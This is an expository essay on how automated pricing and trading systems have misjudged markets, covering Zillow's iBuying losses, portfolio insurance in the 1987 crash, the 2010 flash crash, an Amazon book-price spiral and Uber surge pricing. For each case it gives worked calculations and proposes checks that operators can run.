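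Tomasz Piskorski, one of the researchers, says in an article for Columbia Business School that an error just above 5 per cent of a house's value can attract enough owners of problem houses to make the iBuyers' market share collapse. The three-house example shows why such a small error matters. If its errors were 3 per cent either way instead of 10, the company could offer $293,550, buy from all three kinds of owner and gain $6,450 a house. Buying from everyone stops being profitable when the errors reach about 5.3 per cent, because the minimum price for the owners of the best houses then equals the value of an average house. This figure is so close to Piskorski's partly by luck, since the research model has many more parts, but in both cases the company has only a thin margin to cover its errors.

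Very fast markets are also dangerous for iBuyers. When Buchak and colleagues simulated a market in which ordinary sales took about 30 days, few owners of sound houses still wanted to sell at a discount, and roughly 80 per cent of the houses that iBuyers bought on a "good" signal were faulty. Many American markets were that fast in June 2021, when the median time to find a buyer was under 30 days in about 67 per cent of metropolitan areas, up from 5 per cent a year before. In a 2022 revision of the paper, the researchers argue that iBuyers should have shrunk in these conditions, but they decline to speculate about why Zillow grew instead.

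### What caused Zillow's losses

Zillow blamed its forecasts, and Barton said the company had misjudged future prices in both directions. It made a gain of 5.76 per cent on the houses it sold in the second quarter but expected a loss of 5 to 7 per cent in the fourth. Adverse selection can explain only the losses, since it never makes a house worth more than expected. House price growth had slowed sharply by the autumn of 2021, though prices were still rising, and a forecast based on the earlier pace would have been too high for every house.

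Other iBuyers' margins fell too. Zillow (2021) put the median markup of the four largest iBuyers at 1.8 per cent for houses both bought and sold in the third quarter, down from 6.7 per cent for houses bought in the second quarter. This suggests a market-wide cause, although Zillow was one of the four and made over a third of their purchases.

Managers' decisions made the forecasting error more expensive. Zillow's executives said on the call that they chose to buy faster while their forecasts lagged behind rising prices. A company in that position makes offers that look low, so owners refuse them, and it can grow only by offering more than its estimates support. Amit Seru, another of the researchers, says in *Flip Flop* (Kiger, 2021) that Zillow did this, bidding more for standard houses than its model recommended, and that it also moved into unusual houses that are harder to value.

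Raising offers for standard houses increases the first bracket in the overpayment formula and may even reduce the second, because owners of better houses start to accept. In the example, the company buys a typical mix of houses at $313,500 but still loses money. Moving into unusual houses increases the second bracket, because the company makes larger errors on them and their owners know more about them than it does.

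*Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (Kahn, 2021) describes a Bank of America analysis of more than 300 houses that Zillow had bought and was trying to sell. In Austin, the prices Zillow paid implied a rise of 27 per cent a year since the houses last sold, compared with a five-year city average of 6 per cent. Zillow was asking 7 per cent less for these houses than it had paid. The sample probably makes Zillow's buying look worse than it was, because it leaves out houses that had already sold. The analysis also cannot distinguish offers that were too high from houses with hidden faults, because both lead to a resale below the purchase price.

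Delays probably mattered less. They account for much of the shortfall in third-quarter revenue, because sales that Zillow expected in September moved into the next quarter. But Zillow took the $304 million write-down because it expected to sell houses for less than they had cost. Waiting for renovation doesn't by itself lower a house's price, though it adds to costs and forces the company to forecast prices further ahead.

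Opendoor, the largest iBuyer, dealt with the same kinds of homeowner as Zillow in the same months. It bought 15,181 houses in the third quarter, 79 per cent more than in the second, and sold just under 6,000 for $2.3 billion, according to RISMedia (2021). It forecast similar growth for the following quarter and year. If adverse selection alone had caused Zillow's home-buying business to fail, Opendoor should have been in trouble too. This comparison is inconclusive because iBuyers typically held a house for about 100 days, so many of the houses Opendoor sold that summer were ones it had bought in the spring. Buchak and colleagues also remark that Zillow's rivals seemed to cut back in late 2021, which is hard to reconcile with Opendoor's rising purchases unless the cuts came after September.

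Two smaller rivals also did better than Zillow that quarter. Offerpad made a gross profit of $53.1 million and sold 1,673 houses, RISMedia reported, though it had a net loss after other costs. Redfin began lowering its offers in March because it expected prices to weaken in the summer. Its chief executive, Glenn Kelman, said a company can make this business as large as it likes if it is willing to overpay (RISMedia, 2021). But pricing more carefully than Zillow did not make the business a good one. Redfin closed its house-buying business in 2022, and Piskorski notes that Opendoor's net margins have been persistently negative.

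Adverse selection probably explains a minority of Zillow's loss. Buchak and colleagues estimate that a hidden fault cost an iBuyer about $1,490. Even if every house Zillow bought had such a fault, that would account for only about 6 per cent of the $25,000 it lost on each. But the estimate comes from standard houses in calmer years, and Zillow's errors on unusual houses may have been much larger. An error of 5 per cent on a $376,000 house, the median price iBuyers paid that summer, is nearly $19,000. The researchers' model cannot show how much of the loss came from adverse selection, because it assumes a steady market and so leaves out failed forecasts. Zillow's large gain in the second quarter and its rivals' better results suggest that the forecast and the decision to raise offers caused most of the loss. Adverse selection helps explain why the business had so little margin to absorb their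 effects.

### Following the offers people refuse

A company can separate these causes if it keeps track of every offer, including the ones that owners refuse. Most owners who refuse will sell to someone else, and in many places the price becomes public. The company can then compare both groups of houses with its original estimates:

| Cause of the loss | Houses the company bought | Houses whose owners refused and sold elsewhere |
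|---|---|---|
| Adverse selection | Resell below the estimate | Sell above the estimate |
| Forecast of the market too high | Resell below the estimate | Sell below the estimate |
| Staff raised offers above the estimates | Resell near the estimate, but for less than the company paid | Sell near or above the estimate |
| Delays | Resell near the estimate, but late and after higher costs | Sell near the estimate |

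Real losses will mix these patterns, so the company should also store the parts of each offer separately: the estimate of today's value, the forecast change in prices, and any adjustment by staff. It should record the owner's asking price too, and any needed repairs that it found only after buying.

A pilot should vary the offers at random among comparable houses, at perhaps 94, 97, 100 and 103 per cent of the estimate, and record the acceptance rate and later resale value at each level. Testing the valuation program on past sales is not enough, because that measures its average error across all houses, which is zero in the opening example. With a higher offer, the company pays more for every house it buys, including those it could have bought for less, so the offer should bring in enough extra or better houses to cover the added cost. In the example, raising the offer from $285,000 to $300,000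 wins no new sellers and costs an extra $15,000 a house.

The company should track acceptance rates, which are available within days, because resale values arrive too late to be the only warning. By the time Zillow announced its losses, it had 9,800 houses to sell and contracts to buy another 8,200, according to Kahn. Before the pilot starts, the company should write down the acceptance rate it expects at each level of offer and how far above that rate would make it stop. If far more owners accept than expected, it should assume that it is paying too much and pause new offers in that market until it has looked at some resales. There may be an innocent reason, such as a rival leaving the market, but the company would miss only a few weeks of purchases while it checked, and it could buy thousands of overpriced houses if it continued.

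A normal or low acceptance rate does not show that the system is safe. In the opening example, only two thirds of homeowners accept $300,000, and the third who refuse own the best houses. A company that ignored what homeowners know would expect all of them to accept. At a rate like Zillow's 10 per cent, the few who accept can differ greatly from the many who refuse. The company should therefore compare resale values with its estimates even when acceptance looks normal, and should let its purchases grow only as fast as resales confirm its prices.

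If the comparison shows adverse selection, the company can lower its offers wherever its estimates are least reliable, or stop buying there. It can also make the offer depend on an inspection, but that gives up some of the speed that attracted the owner. Relying on owners' reports about their houses is a poor substitute for an inspection, and Zhang, Lu and Gui identify it as a source of adverse selection in *iBuyer vs Agent*. The same check suits any system that makes offers to people who have information it lacks, including systems used for lending, insurance and auction bidding. Economists call the problem the winner's curse when it occurs at auctions, and language models can be subject to it too. How far a system's estimates are likely to be wrong depends on what it buys. Buchak and colleagues suggest that dealers have long been common in the car trade partly because cars are more alike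 than houses and easier to price.

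## Checking whether anyone will take the other side of a large order

A program selling a large amount in a financial market has to account for how far the price must fall before enough people will buy. In October 1987 many American institutions relied on a computerised plan for selling as share prices fell, and the price had to fall much further than the plan allowed for before enough buyers appeared.

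### Portfolio insurance

A put option gives its holder the right to sell something at a fixed price. Suppose a pension fund owns $100 million of shares and buys a put that lets it sell them for $95 million at the end of the year. The fund keeps any gains, and the most it can lose is $5 million plus the price of the option.

Portfolio insurance copied this protection without using an option. A program calculated how to split the fund between shares and cash at each level of the market. It sold as prices fell, to limit the damage from further falls, and bought again as prices rose. Selling low and buying high costs money, but the insurers expected to lose less than a put would have cost, according to stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, whose author worked on the official investigation. Most insurers traded index futures instead of shares, because futures were cheaper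 to trade and many insurers had no authority to sell their clients' shares (Carlson, 2007, *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*).

Rubinstein (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, says that portfolio insurance requires low trading costs and prices that move without jumps, so that the program can sell at each level on the way down. Both conditions depend on other investors being ready to buy at close to the current price. That was a reasonable assumption for one fund acting alone.

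The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), usually called the Brady Commission after its chairman, estimated that portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares by October 1987, after growing more than fourfold that year. A typical program sold over 20 per cent of a portfolio when the market fell by 10 per cent, so a fall of that size called for sales of at least $12 billion. The specialists, the dealers responsible for orderly trading on the New York Stock Exchange, had no more than $3 billion to buy with.

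Such sales can lower prices and so trigger more sales. At the Commission's lower figure, each 1 per cent fall in prices requires about $1.2 billion of sales. Suppose, for illustration, that every $1 billion of sales lowers prices by half a per cent. An initial fall of 1 per cent then causes a further fall of 0.6 per cent, which causes another of 0.36 per cent, and so on, until prices have fallen by 2.5 per cent in total. If every $1 billion lowered prices by 0.8 per cent instead, the total would be 25 per cent. The insurers' plans assumed that their own sales would hardly move the price.

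### October 1987

Share prices began to fall on Wednesday 14 October, after poor trade figures and a proposal to end tax benefits for company takeovers. By Friday evening the market was down about 10 per cent. Under their programs, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion. One adviser told a fund it should sell 70 per cent of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could see the insurers had fallen behind, and some sold first in the hope of buying back at a lower price.

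On Monday 19 October, portfolio insurers sold about 34,500 futures contracts, worth $4 billion, and three of them also sold nearly $2 billion of shares. One fund sold thirteen batches of shares worth just under $100 million each. The Dow Jones average lost 22.6 per cent and the main index future lost 29 per cent. Even so, the insurers sold only a small fraction of what their programs required.

Both markets handled record volume that day. The Brady Commission collected figures for about three quarters of the futures trading, and they show who bought what the insurers sold:

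| Group | Contracts bought | Contracts sold | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio insurers | 964 | 34,446 | −33,482 |
| Institutions trading for short-term profit | 38,482 | 22,098 | +16,384 |
| Index arbitrageurs | 13,500 | 1,100 | +12,400 |
| Market makers on the exchange floor | 48,487 | 46,753 | +1,734 |

The market makers traded more than anyone else, but their net purchases came to only about 5 per cent of what the insurers sold. The arbitrageurs bought far more, but they sold shares at the same time to profit from the difference in price, so they moved the selling to the stock exchange without absorbing it. The Commission concluded that shares and futures were one market, and that the insurers, who had thought of the futures market as a separate supply of buyers, had relied on an "illusion of liquidity".

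In the afternoon, delays in the stock exchange's order system made arbitrage difficult. The arbitrageurs stopped buying futures, whose price then fell well below the value of the shares in the index. The gap made shares look expensive to potential buyers and also looked like a forecast of further falls.

### Why other investors did not buy

Shares were almost a quarter cheaper than on Friday, but many investors with money to spend still stayed away. Grossman (1987) had offered an explanation in August 1987, two months before the crash, in *An Analysis of the Implications for Stock and Futures Price Volatility*. When many investors want protection against a fall, the price of real put options rises. Other investors then know to expect large price swings and can keep money ready to profit from them. If funds copy puts with trading programs instead, other investors don't get this information.

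Grossman's model has three dates. At the first, a fraction f of investors choose portfolio insurance, and other investors decide how much money, M, to keep available for buying at temporarily low prices. Keeping it available is costly because they give up what they could have earned on investments they can't sell quickly, such as mortgages. At the second date, news arrives and the investors with portfolio insurance trade. The price then depends on f and M. At the third date, the price returns to what the shares are really worth.

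If the other investors knew f, the level of insurance, they would set aside more money when it was high, because they would expect larger price swings and better bargains. They don't know it, so the amount they set aside, M, suits an average level. When f is unusually high, M is too small. The price then falls below the shares' real worth, even though nobody in the model is foolish or frightened, because the buyers' money is elsewhere and can't return in time.

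*Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (Gennotte and Leland, 1990) considers investors who have the money to buy but misread the price. They use prices as evidence of what other people know, so a fall caused by automatic selling can look to them like a fall caused by bad news. They then lower their estimate of what shares are worth instead of buying. This makes the market much less liquid than in traditional models, and a fairly small amount of automatic selling can cause a crash. In a 1991 book quoted in *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets*, the economist Merton Miller similarly wrote that some observers believed the public could not tell the insurers' "informationless" trades from those of people who knew something.

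Both explanations leave some behaviour unexplained. Portfolio insurance was public knowledge. Carlson notes that on 12 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported fears that it "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks". Several large traders understood the insurers' position well enough to sell ahead of them. But investors who know only that more selling is coming have a good reason to wait or sell. To buy with confidence, they also need to know how much selling is left, and nobody outside the insurance firms knew that.

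Practical obstacles also kept buyers away. Carlson describes trades that the stock exchange reported more than an hour late, and record demands for cash deposits to cover losses on futures. Investors who buy because shares are cheap don't follow a formula, as the Brady Commission pointed out, and they need time to study prices before buying. The insurers' programs didn't allow for this. *Comments on the Market Crash*, written six months later, also called for models that account for the limited pool of investors available at any one time.

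Grossman suggested telling buyers in advance. Some brokers already practised "sunshine trading", in which they announced a large order a fixed time before bringing it to market. This gives buyers time to find money and shows them that the seller is not acting on bad news. The warning also gives other traders a chance to sell first, as some did in 1987. Stating the order's size reduces this danger, because everyone can see when the selling will end.

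### How much of the crash did portfolio insurance cause?

According to the cascade theory, falling prices set off automatic selling, which pushed prices down further. *Stock Market Crashes* (1993), a review by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, called this perhaps the most widely held view of the crash. American regulators were less sure at the time. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) thought that futures trading had made the falls faster and worse but was not their sole cause. Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 1988) found "inherent problems" with the theory and thought it described at most a brief adjustment between share and futures prices, which resulted from the wider fall and did not cause it.

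The Brady Commission attributed over 40 per cent of futures volume on 19 October to portfolio insurers, while *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987* puts their share of the selling at 12 to 24 per cent. These figures are closer than they look because the Commission left out the market makers' own trades. If those are included, the insurers' 34,500 contracts come to about 21 per cent of the 162,000 traded, which is within the lower range.

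Shiller (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions as Factors in the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, doubts that such percentages measure the invention's effect. Investors had long used simple rules for selling when prices fell, and some buyers of portfolio insurance would have sold anyway. In Shiller's survey just after the crash, 10.2 per cent of institutional investors had some rule for selling to limit losses, but only 5.5 per cent used portfolio insurance. About half the institutions said they had been thinking or talking about the crash of 1929 in the preceding days. Shiller suggests that many investors were already half expecting a crash and took the previous week's falls as its beginning.

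The survey counts investors, not the money they managed, so it is weak evidence of how much the insurers sold. A more serious difficulty is that London's share index had fallen 10 per cent by midday on Monday, before New York opened. Portfolio insurance was mainly an American product, so something other than the programs was pushing prices down.

Kyle and Obizhaeva's *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, however, gives a reason to think the insurers' sales were large enough to matter. It compares the size of an order with the market's liquidity, after allowing for business happening faster in some markets than in others. With this adjustment, the fall predicted from the sales of October 1987 is consistent with the actual one, whereas conventional models imply that the sales were too small to cause it.

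The insurers probably made a serious fall much worse, but nobody has shown how much of it they caused. Their plan failed regardless of their share in the fall. According to Rubinstein, most of the programs kept losses within the promised limit, but many did worse than their owners expected. The funds needed buyers most in a general panic, when buyers were hardest to find.

### Twenty minutes in May 2010

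By 2010, programs also did much of the market making. *Market opacity and fragility* (2025) describes a suspicion that electronic trading has made liquidity more fragile, so that small changes can have large effects on it, but notes that liquidity also disappeared in earlier crashes. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is the best-documented example from the electronic period.

Markets were already turbulent that day. A large fund wanted to protect its shares by selling 75,000 E-Mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion. It gave the order to an execution algorithm that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. American regulators reconstructed what happened next, in a report that Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote in *The Flash Crash*. The times are in the afternoon in New York:

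| Time | Events |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The algorithm starts selling. High-frequency traders, arbitrageurs and fundamental buyers take the contracts. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell too, and the price falls about 3 per cent in four minutes. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, many with one another, but add only about 200 to their holdings. |
| 2:45:28 | Orders to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1 per cent of the number that morning. An automatic safeguard pauses trading for five seconds. |
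| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon begins to rise. |
| About 2:52 | The algorithm finishes its order. |
| 3:08 | The price is nearly back to its level before the fall. |

Arbitrageurs spread the fall to the stock market by buying E-Minis and selling shares. The Dow Jones average was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest and closed 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Individual shares kept falling after the E-Mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 prices.

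### Why high volume was misleading

A limit of 9 per cent of volume would have been cautious if volume had measured how many contracts people wanted to buy and keep. But when a high-frequency trader buys a contract from the algorithm and resells it a few seconds later, volume rises by two contracts, even though nobody has yet agreed to keep the one the fund wanted to sell. The algorithm then sells more because volume has risen.

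The strength of this feedback depends on how often contracts change hands. Let B be the number of contracts traded each minute for unrelated reasons, and let m be the total trading caused by each contract the algorithm sells, including the original sale. If total volume settles at V, the algorithm sells 0.09V a minute, so

V = B + 0.09mV

which gives

V = B / (1 − 0.09m)

The following table is an illustration, with an invented figure of 10,000 contracts a minute for B:

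| m | Total volume per minute | Algorithm's sales per minute | Time to sell 75,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,000 (1.1B) | 990 | 76 minutes |
| 5 | 18,200 (1.8B) | 1,640 | 46 minutes |
| 10 | 100,000 (10B) | 9,000 | 8 minutes |

If m is above about 11, volume never settles. At 12, it grows by at least 8 per cent every minute until the order ends. The formula simplifies real trading, where m changes from minute to minute and volume takes time to build up, but it shows why selling at a fixed percentage of volume doesn't fix the speed of the sale. Under the same instruction, the fund could take over an hour to sell its contracts or less than ten minutes, depending on what its counterparts did with them.

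The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in the thirteen minutes before the pause. If it kept to its target, total volume averaged about 30,000 contracts a minute, compared with about 5,900 during the previous three days. Trading was heavy all day, so some of that increase had nothing to do with the order.

Volume didn't show how far the number of waiting buy orders had fallen. If the 1,050 contracts left at 2:45 were under 1 per cent of the morning's total, buyers had been waiting for more than 100,000 contracts that morning, and a sell order for 75,000 would have looked manageable. By the pause, the fund still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, nearly forty times what the waiting orders could take. The exchange published the waiting orders closest to the current price in real time, so the algorithm could have slowed down as they disappeared, but its instructions didn't refer to them.

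According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the fund could instead have sold the contracts as a single block, given the order to a specialist broker, or managed the sale personally. The regulators said the fund had made a sale of similar size before, using a mixture of manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. That sale took more than five hours.

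### What the trading accounts show

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues had records of every E-Mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with a code for each of more than 15,000 accounts. They looked for intermediaries, meaning accounts that bought and sold all day but kept little. An account qualified if it had traded at least ten contracts on one of the first three days, usually ended the day with a position no larger than 5 per cent of its daily volume, and stayed close to that position during the day. They labelled the sixteen most active "High Frequency Traders" and the rest "Market Makers". They based these labels on trading before the crash, so an account's behaviour on 6 May could not affect its label.

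On each of the four days, the intermediaries' combined net holdings stayed at or below 6,000 contracts, which is 8 per cent of what the fund wanted to sell. High-frequency traders did over a third of the trading, and anyone who judged their capacity by that share would have greatly overestimated it.

Kirilenko and colleagues then compared changes in each group's holdings with price changes, second by second. High-frequency traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, and this pattern did not change during the crash. Market makers normally did the opposite within each second, but their pattern changed during the crash. Just before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, while the market makers kept theirs until afterwards. These comparisons can't show what caused what, because prices and holdings affect each other.

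Judging by the records, high-frequency traders seem to have done what they always did that afternoon, holding very little and selling it again quickly, though they are often accused of having abandoned the market. The fund's mistake was to rely on traders who had never behaved like the buyers it needed. Nobody in the E-Mini market, including them, was obliged to keep offering to buy.

In the minutes before the crash, the fundamental sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than the fundamental buyers bought. Traders whom the researchers call opportunistic bought most of the difference, and many of them were probably selling shares at the same time. Arbitrageurs did the same in 1987. In both crashes, these traders could buy far more contracts than the market makers could, but only while somebody was willing to buy the shares they were selling.

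### The dispute over the cause

CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-Minis trade, denied that the order was to blame. It said that the order made up less than 9 per cent of volume while it lasted, that such orders were legitimate and normal, and that the fund sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. The last point is correct, since the fund sold about 40,000 of its 75,000 contracts after the pause. But the share of volume is weak evidence. If the same contracts change hands many times, a seller can supply most of the contracts that buyers end up holding and still make up only 9 per cent of trading.

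The sales after the pause are also evidence against a simple version of the regulators' account. The algorithm sold faster during the recovery than during the fall, yet the price rose, so the order alone was not enough to cause a crash. If it did cause the crash, it did so when few buyers were waiting, and it became harmless once they returned.

Menkveld and Yueshen studied the fund's own trades and found, according to Kirilenko and colleagues, that half of its sell orders were limit orders and half were market orders. The market orders contradict Nanex's claim that the fund never sold at whatever price buyers were offering. Menkveld and Yueshen also argue that the usual arbitrage between the E-Mini and a fund that tracks the same index may have broken down during the crash. If so, the E-Mini lost its largest group of buyers as prices fell, much as the futures market had on the afternoon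 of 19 October 1987.

In 2015 American prosecutors offered a different explanation. They charged Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London, with placing large orders to sell E-Minis that he intended to cancel. This practice, called spoofing, works by making other traders expect a fall. The prosecutors said his orders had helped to unbalance the market on the day of the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. His plea does not show that he caused the crash, and his spoofing program had stopped shortly before the steepest part of the fall.

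In the same year, Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin carried out the most direct test by examining the whole E-Mini order book, including orders that never led to a trade. They thought it highly unlikely that Sarao's spoofing had caused the crash. Their data were consistent with the regulators' explanation that a large order had been badly executed in an already weak market.

Kyle and Obizhaeva offer some support for that explanation. The 2010 fall was somewhat larger than they would predict from the size of the order, and they suggest that selling too quickly may have made it worse. The 1929 crash was somewhat smaller than predicted, possibly because people sold more slowly. On balance, the evidence favours the regulators' account, if the order is treated as one cause among several. The fund did not create the shortage of buyers, but its algorithm could not detect it.

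### Two later crashes

Early in the Asian trading day on 7 October 2016, the pound fell by about 9 per cent against the dollar within minutes, then soon recovered much of the loss. An investigation by the Bank for International Settlements found no single cause. Few dealers were active at that hour, and some traders, like the portfolio insurers, had to sell as the price fell, in their case to hedge options. When a safeguard paused trading in currency futures, some automated dealers lost the price they relied on and withdrew. The same kind of pause that had helped the E-Mini in 2010 may therefore have made this fall worse.

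On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it, and the remaining $189 billion went to an execution algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of European shares before the trader cancelled. British markets were closed for a holiday and trading elsewhere was thin. Swedish shares briefly fell by as much as 8 per cent. The order began as a typing error, but an algorithm that compared each sale with the orders waiting to buy would still have done less damage.

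### Sizing the order

The check begins with a list of who is expected to buy and how much each group can keep. Intermediaries count only for the small amount they hold, however much they trade. Arbitrageurs can take more, but the owner must then ask who will buy what they sell in the other market. If the list has too few buyers who would keep the asset, the order is too large for the time allowed.

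The owner should then measure how many buy orders remain on bad days at prices it could accept, and how quickly new ones replace those it fills. An average over ordinary days is a poor guide because the number can collapse, as it did when it fell from about 100,000 contracts to 1,050. Some waiting orders may also be fake, as Sarao's were, so the rate of replacement after real sales is better evidence than the number displayed.

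A rough limit on speed follows from these figures. Let D be the number of contracts that buyers are still waiting for under stress, k the share of them that the seller is willing to take, and n the number of times a minute that new orders replace the ones taken. Then

maximum sales per minute = k · D · n

Suppose D is 1,000 contracts, the seller takes a tenth, and the orders refill once a minute. The seller is then limited to 100 contracts a minute, and selling 75,000 would take 750 minutes, or nearly two days of stock-market trading. The seller's share and the refill rate are invented figures. The seller could go faster in calmer conditions, but finishing in twenty minutes would depend heavily on the calm lasting.

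If two days is too long, a faster algorithm won't solve the problem. A fund that needs protection quickly can buy a real put option beforehand, sell a block to a buyer who has agreed a price, or start with a smaller position. Each has a cost that is known in advance. Portfolio insurance looked cheaper than put options partly because its users did not count the effect of their own sales on prices.

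The owner should also add up everyone else's orders. No single fund's sales explain the trouble in 1987, because tens of billions of dollars were managed under similar rules. Anyone buying a trading system should ask the supplier how much money the same system manages, and what it would buy or sell across all those accounts if prices fell 10 per cent. If the supplier can't answer, the owner should assume that others will be selling at the same time.

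Simulation can test the algorithm's rule before it handles real money. The simulated market has to react to the new orders, which recorded prices can't do. It needs intermediaries with small limits on their holdings, fundamental buyers who take minutes or hours to respond, and other sellers using the same rule. The owner should raise m until the algorithm's sales begin to trigger more and more selling, and see whether anything in its instructions stops them. The algorithm can still limit its sales to a percentage of volume, but it should also have a minimum price, a minimum time for the whole order, and a rule for slowing down as waiting orders disappear.

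During a real sale, it is most useful for the owner to compare the predicted price fall for each batch with the actual one. If prices fall further than predicted while volume rises, the algorithm should treat the extra volume as a warning and sell less. In 2010, the fund's algorithm instead sold more in each minute that followed heavier trading.

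## Keeping price rules tied to what buyers will pay and accept

A rule that copies rivals' prices is safe only while someone in the market is watching what buyers pay. In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were basing their prices on each other's, and neither was watching what buyers paid.

### *The Making of a Fly*

Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly* is a 1992 textbook on developmental biology that had gone out of print. A researcher in Michael Eisen's laboratory at Berkeley wanted to buy a copy. Eisen's *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* reports that Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones for more than a million dollars each. Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011) gives the prices of the new copies as $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95. A seller called profnath listed the cheaper copy, and bordeebook listed the more expensive one.

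Eisen checked the page every day and worked out both rules. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, just low enough to be the cheapest. A few hours later, bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. If bordeebook starts the day at a price of p, it ends the day at

1.270589 × 0.9983 × p ≈ 1.2684p

After n days the price is 1.2684ⁿ × p, where p is the starting price, so it doubles about every three days. Starting from $2,198,177.95, ten daily rounds bring the price to within a hundred dollars of its $23,698,655.93 peak. That fits the dates in January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), which reports that Eisen watched the price from 8 to 18 April.

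On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, which is 1.27 times as much. Nobody recorded where the climb had begun. If it began at $134.97, it took about 51 rounds, or seven weeks:

| Rounds | bordeebook's price |
|---|---|
| 0 | $134.97 |
| 10 | $1,455 |
| 20 | $15,700 |
| 30 | $169,000 |
| 40 | $1.8 million |
| 50 | $19.7 million |

More generally, if one seller sets its price at a times the other's, and the other sets its price at b times the first's, each round multiplies both prices by ab. Prices grow without limit if ab is above 1 and shrink towards zero if it is below 1. Two sellers who each undercut the other by 1 per cent would halve their prices in about 35 rounds. Buyers can't stop the rise or the fall, because neither rule depends on whether anyone buys.

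Each rule still relied on assumptions about buyers. Profnath's made sense if buyers choose the cheapest new copy and if bordeebook's price was close to what they would pay. Bordeebook's rule is harder to explain, since buyers normally choose the cheaper of two identical books. Bordeebook may have expected buyers to pay extra because it had many more customer ratings. Eisen prefers the conjecture that bordeebook did not have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if somebody placed an order. The extra 27 per cent would then have covered its costs and left a profit.

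Either rule would have worked against a seller with a fixed price. If profnath had kept its price at $100, bordeebook's would have stayed at $127.06.

### Surge pricing and fairness

A pricing program can also follow demand closely and still misjudge people. Uber's program automatically raises fares when requests outnumber available cars, a practice called surge pricing. On 15 December 2014, a gunman took 17 people hostage in a café in Sydney's business district. As people ordered Uber cars to leave the area, fares rose to four times their usual level, according to The Next Web's *Uber apologizes for raising fares during the Sydney Siege* (2014).

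Several hours into the siege, Uber defended the fares on Twitter as a way to bring more drivers to the area, Netimperative (2014) reported. After an outcry, Uber offered free rides out of the district and refunded the higher fares. In its statement *An Apology* (Curran, 2014), the company called its failure to stop surge pricing immediately "the wrong decision".

Uber had some warning of this, because it had already agreed with American regulators to cap surge pricing during national emergencies (NDTV, 2014). In June 2017 it still depended on staff hearing the news. It suspended surge pricing nearly an hour after the London Bridge attack began, and again refunded passengers (Fortune, 2017).

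The program correctly detected that more people in Sydney wanted rides. Higher fares may also have attracted drivers, as Uber said. But the program didn't account for how those fares would affect passengers' opinion of Uber after the ride.

The classic evidence on such opinions comes from Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*. They telephoned randomly selected residents of Toronto and Vancouver in 1984 and 1985, described a business decision, and asked whether it was fair. About a hundred to 160 people answered each of these questions:

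| Decision | Share calling it unfair |
|---|---|
| A shop raises snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm | 82% |
| A grocer raises lettuce by 30 cents because the wholesale price rose by 30 cents | 21% |
| A grocer raises the price of peanut butter already in stock because new stock will cost more | 79% |
| A dealer charges $200 above list price for a car in short supply | 71% |
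| A dealer stops giving a $200 discount on a car in short supply | 42% |
| A landlord raises the rent by $40 more than planned because the tenant's new job is nearby | 91% |
| A shop auctions its last popular doll before Christmas | 74% |
| The same auction, with the proceeds going to UNICEF | 21% |

Kahneman and colleagues explain the pattern with a principle they call dual entitlement. Customers feel entitled to the price they are used to, and they accept that the firm is entitled to its usual profit. They therefore think it fair for a firm to pass on higher costs, but unfair for it to raise its profit by charging them more than usual. The size of the increase mattered less than the reason for it. When a grocery chain charged more in a town where it had no competitor, people objected about as strongly to an extra 5 per cent as to an extra 15.

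A pricing program that responds only to demand will make exactly the increases that people in the survey disliked most. Whether this costs the firm money depends on how many customers leave. Let Δ be the extra profit on each sale, V the profit the firm expects from a customer in future, and λ the share of buyers who leave because of the increase. The increase pays only if

Δ > λV

If the shovel shop gains $5 a shovel and would normally earn another $40 from each buyer, it loses money once more than 12.5 per cent of them go elsewhere. In the survey, 68 per cent said they would switch to a chemist's five minutes further away if the nearer one raised prices while a competitor was temporarily closed. If a fifth of those people did as they said, the shop would lose money by raising its price. The formula also leaves out people who hear about the price but didn't pay it, and in Sydney they were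 probably the larger group.

Answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence of what customers do, but Kahneman and colleagues also report an experiment with real money. Students could split $10 evenly with a stranger who had treated someone else fairly, or $12 evenly with one who had been unfair. About three quarters chose the $10 split, each giving up a dollar to avoid rewarding unfairness.

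The survey is forty years old, and opinions about particular prices change. Kahneman and colleagues expected this, because people come to treat any stable arrangement as normal. Many travellers now accept that flights and rides cost more at busy times. The reaction in Sydney suggests that they accept higher prices during rush hours and on rainy evenings but not in emergencies, which the program could not distinguish from ordinary busy times.

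### Drivers who learned the rule

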